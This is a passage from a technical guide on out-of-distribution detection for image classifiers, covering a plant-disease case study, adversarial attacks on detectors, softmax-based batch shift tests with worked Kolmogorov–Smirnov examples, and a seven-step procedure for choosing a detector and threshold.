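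The differences in performance are also small. Some AUGRC differences in the paper are too large to be percentages, so the values are presumably in thousandths. On that scale, with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, a regret of 1 corresponds to 0.4 percentage points of AUROC, and the improvement over CTM on near-OOD data is about half a percentage point.

The method works only between closely related convolutional networks. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well, and fitting the regressions on other transformers didn't help. For classifiers built on self-supervised features, the predictions failed on far-OOD data. The method also standardizes the eight numbers across many networks of the same architecture, which someone with a single network can't do. For now, the measurements help explain why rankings differ, but I wouldn't skip a direct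 test because of them.

### A plant disease classifier

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* shows how badly the standard scores can do outside the usual datasets. The classifier is a pretrained ResNet-18, fine-tuned to label photos of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The OOD images are cars, textures and flowers. The table gives AUROC, and its last column gives accuracy averaged over the five classes.

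| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Energy, same network | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% | 93.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Fine-tuning for energy | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |

An AUROC of 41.5% means that a flower got a higher confidence than an apple leaf more often than not. Cars were almost as hard to detect, although a person would call them far-OOD. A builder therefore can't assume that obviously foreign images are easy to detect.

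The features contained more information than the outputs. On flowers, the distance to the five nearest training images had an AUROC of 81% with the original network. The paper gives MSP's AUROC as 58% in that comparison, which conflicts with the 41.5% in its main results, but the distance is far better than either. The last two methods in the table trained on 1,600 photos of unrelated objects, and fine-tuning for energy reduced accuracy by about one point. The paper reports one result per method and no spread over training seeds, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 41.5% and 95.2% is too large for this to matter.

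### Inputs that someone has altered on purpose

All the tests so far use images that nobody designed to fool the detector, but small deliberate changes to an image can defeat these scores. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) changed pixel values by at most about 3%. When the changes made OOD images look ID, the AUROC of MSP, energy and GEN on CIFAR-10 fell below 5%. Their defense, which scores many noisy copies of each image, raised AUROC only to slightly above 50%. A system needs other safeguards if people have a reason to get past its detector.

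### Testing a whole batch for shift

Testing a batch of inputs is a separate task from OOD detection. A batch test checks whether the inputs as a group come from the same distribution as the ID data, but it doesn't identify which inputs are OOD. For example, if a hospital replaces a scanner and every image becomes slightly grainier, no single image may be strange enough to flag, but a thousand together can show that something has changed.

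Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested a simple method that uses the whole softmax vector:

1. Run the classifier on held-out ID inputs and on the new batch.
2. For each class c, compare the two sets of probabilities p_c with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
3. Raise an alarm if the smallest of the C p-values is below α/C, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

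Z_c = max_t |F_c(t) − G_c(t)|

F_c(t) is the share of held-out inputs with p_c at or below t, and G_c(t) is the same share for the batch. Dividing α by C is the Bonferroni correction. Without it, a classifier with many classes would often raise false alarms, because each class adds a test that can fail by chance.

With ten classes, 10,000 held-out images, a batch of 100 and an α of 5%, an alarm requires a gap of about 0.17 for at least one class. If the truck probability exceeds 0.1 in 5% of the held-out images but in 25% of the batch, the gap is at least 0.20, which is enough to raise an alarm. With 1,000 classes, the required gap rises to about 0.23, so a gap of 0.20 would not raise one. With ten classes and a batch of 1,000 images, a gap of 0.06 is enough.

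Because each class has its own test, the method can detect when truck replaces wolf as the usual runner-up for dogs, even if MSP and entropy stay the same. But testing each class separately can miss changes in which probabilities occur together. Suppose half of the images are dogs with wolf second and half are buses with truck second. If the runner-ups swap, every class keeps exactly the same distribution of probabilities.

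Rabanser and colleagues simulated many kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and missing classes, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The table shows how often three methods detected these shifts.

| Batch size | One test per softmax entry | One test per pixel value | Test of the predicted labels only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 46% |
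| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | 57% |

The averages combine very different detection rates. With 10,000 images, the softmax tests caught strong rotations and shifts every time but weak noise only 10% of the time. With 1,000 images, they caught 84% of shifts that affected the whole batch and 54% of those that affected a tenth of it. Finding a few OOD images among thousands of normal ones requires a detector that scores each image.

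A test can raise an alarm even when accuracy hasn't dropped. The tests even found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, whose sixes slant slightly differently, but this difference didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) also reports many false alarms of this kind. The study included a softmax batch test among 15 baselines for tabular foundation models, which take a table of labeled examples along with new rows and predict the missing labels without further training. It covered 14 datasets with batches of 128 rows, and counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. On average, the softmax test raised an alarm for 88% of batches with harmful shifts and 53% of batches with harmless ones. On an income dataset, it raised an alarm every time, even though accuracy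 was 9.4 points higher on the new data.

CALD, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, briefly retrains the model's last layers to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while still labeling a set of known ID examples correctly. If this is unusually easy, the batch probably differs from the ID data. CALD caught 95% of harmful shifts and raised an alarm for 43% of harmless ones with one of the two models tested, and 77% and 53% with the other. These results relied on known OOD data to choose the learning rate.

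The practical response to an alarm is to label a random sample of the batch and estimate accuracy from it. With 200 inputs and an accuracy around 85%, the estimate is good to about 5 percentage points, which is enough to spot a serious drop.

### How to choose

**1. Deciding what to catch.** MSP and GEN are good choices for catching familiar inputs that the classifier mislabels. If OOD inputs matter as well, SIRC is worth trying, since it combines MSP with the features. A batch test run alongside the detector can catch gradual changes across many inputs. The remaining steps are for detecting unknown classes.

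**2. Check which values are available.** The table lists reasonable candidates. MSP belongs in every comparison as the baseline.

| Available values | Try first | Then try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities only | Entropy, GEN | KL matching |
| Logits | Energy, MaxLogit | LogitGap |
| Features of a convolutional network | Energy, Mahalanobis++ | kNN, CTM, CORE |
| Features of a transformer | Mahalanobis++, ViM | PCA reconstruction error, CORE |

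**3. The number of classes narrows the choice.** With two classes, only scores that use logits or features can improve on MSP. With about ten classes and high accuracy, templates help little. With hundreds of classes, KL matching is worth trying, and GEN and LogitGap should leave out the least likely classes. With tens of thousands, KL matching uses too much memory.

**4. The number of ID examples affects the choice of detector.** If there are fewer examples in total than feature dimensions, the Mahalanobis distance needs a shrunk covariance matrix. Five held-out images per class are too few for templates. A separate threshold for each class ideally needs around 1,000 images per class. With less data, a single threshold is safer.

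**5. The best choice depends on which inputs are likely to turn up.** Distances are most useful for inputs that look different from the training data. If all the training images come from one narrow domain, a domain filter should go in front of the main detector. No score is reliable for classes closely related to the known ones, and it may help more to collect examples of those classes or list their names. Training with examples can improve detection far more than switching scores, as it did with the apple leaves.

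**6. Testing two or three candidates.** Unrelated images can stand in for far-OOD inputs. Near-OOD inputs can come from classes left out when training a copy of the classifier. Those classes must also be left out of the data used for class means, templates and thresholds. MSP should remain the choice unless another score beats it by more than chance would explain on the kind of input that matters most.

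**7. The threshold should be set on fresh ID data.** Once the detector is running, it helps to label a random sample of the inputs it flags and of those it accepts. The accepted inputs show which OOD inputs get through, and they make a better test set for the next version than any public benchmark.
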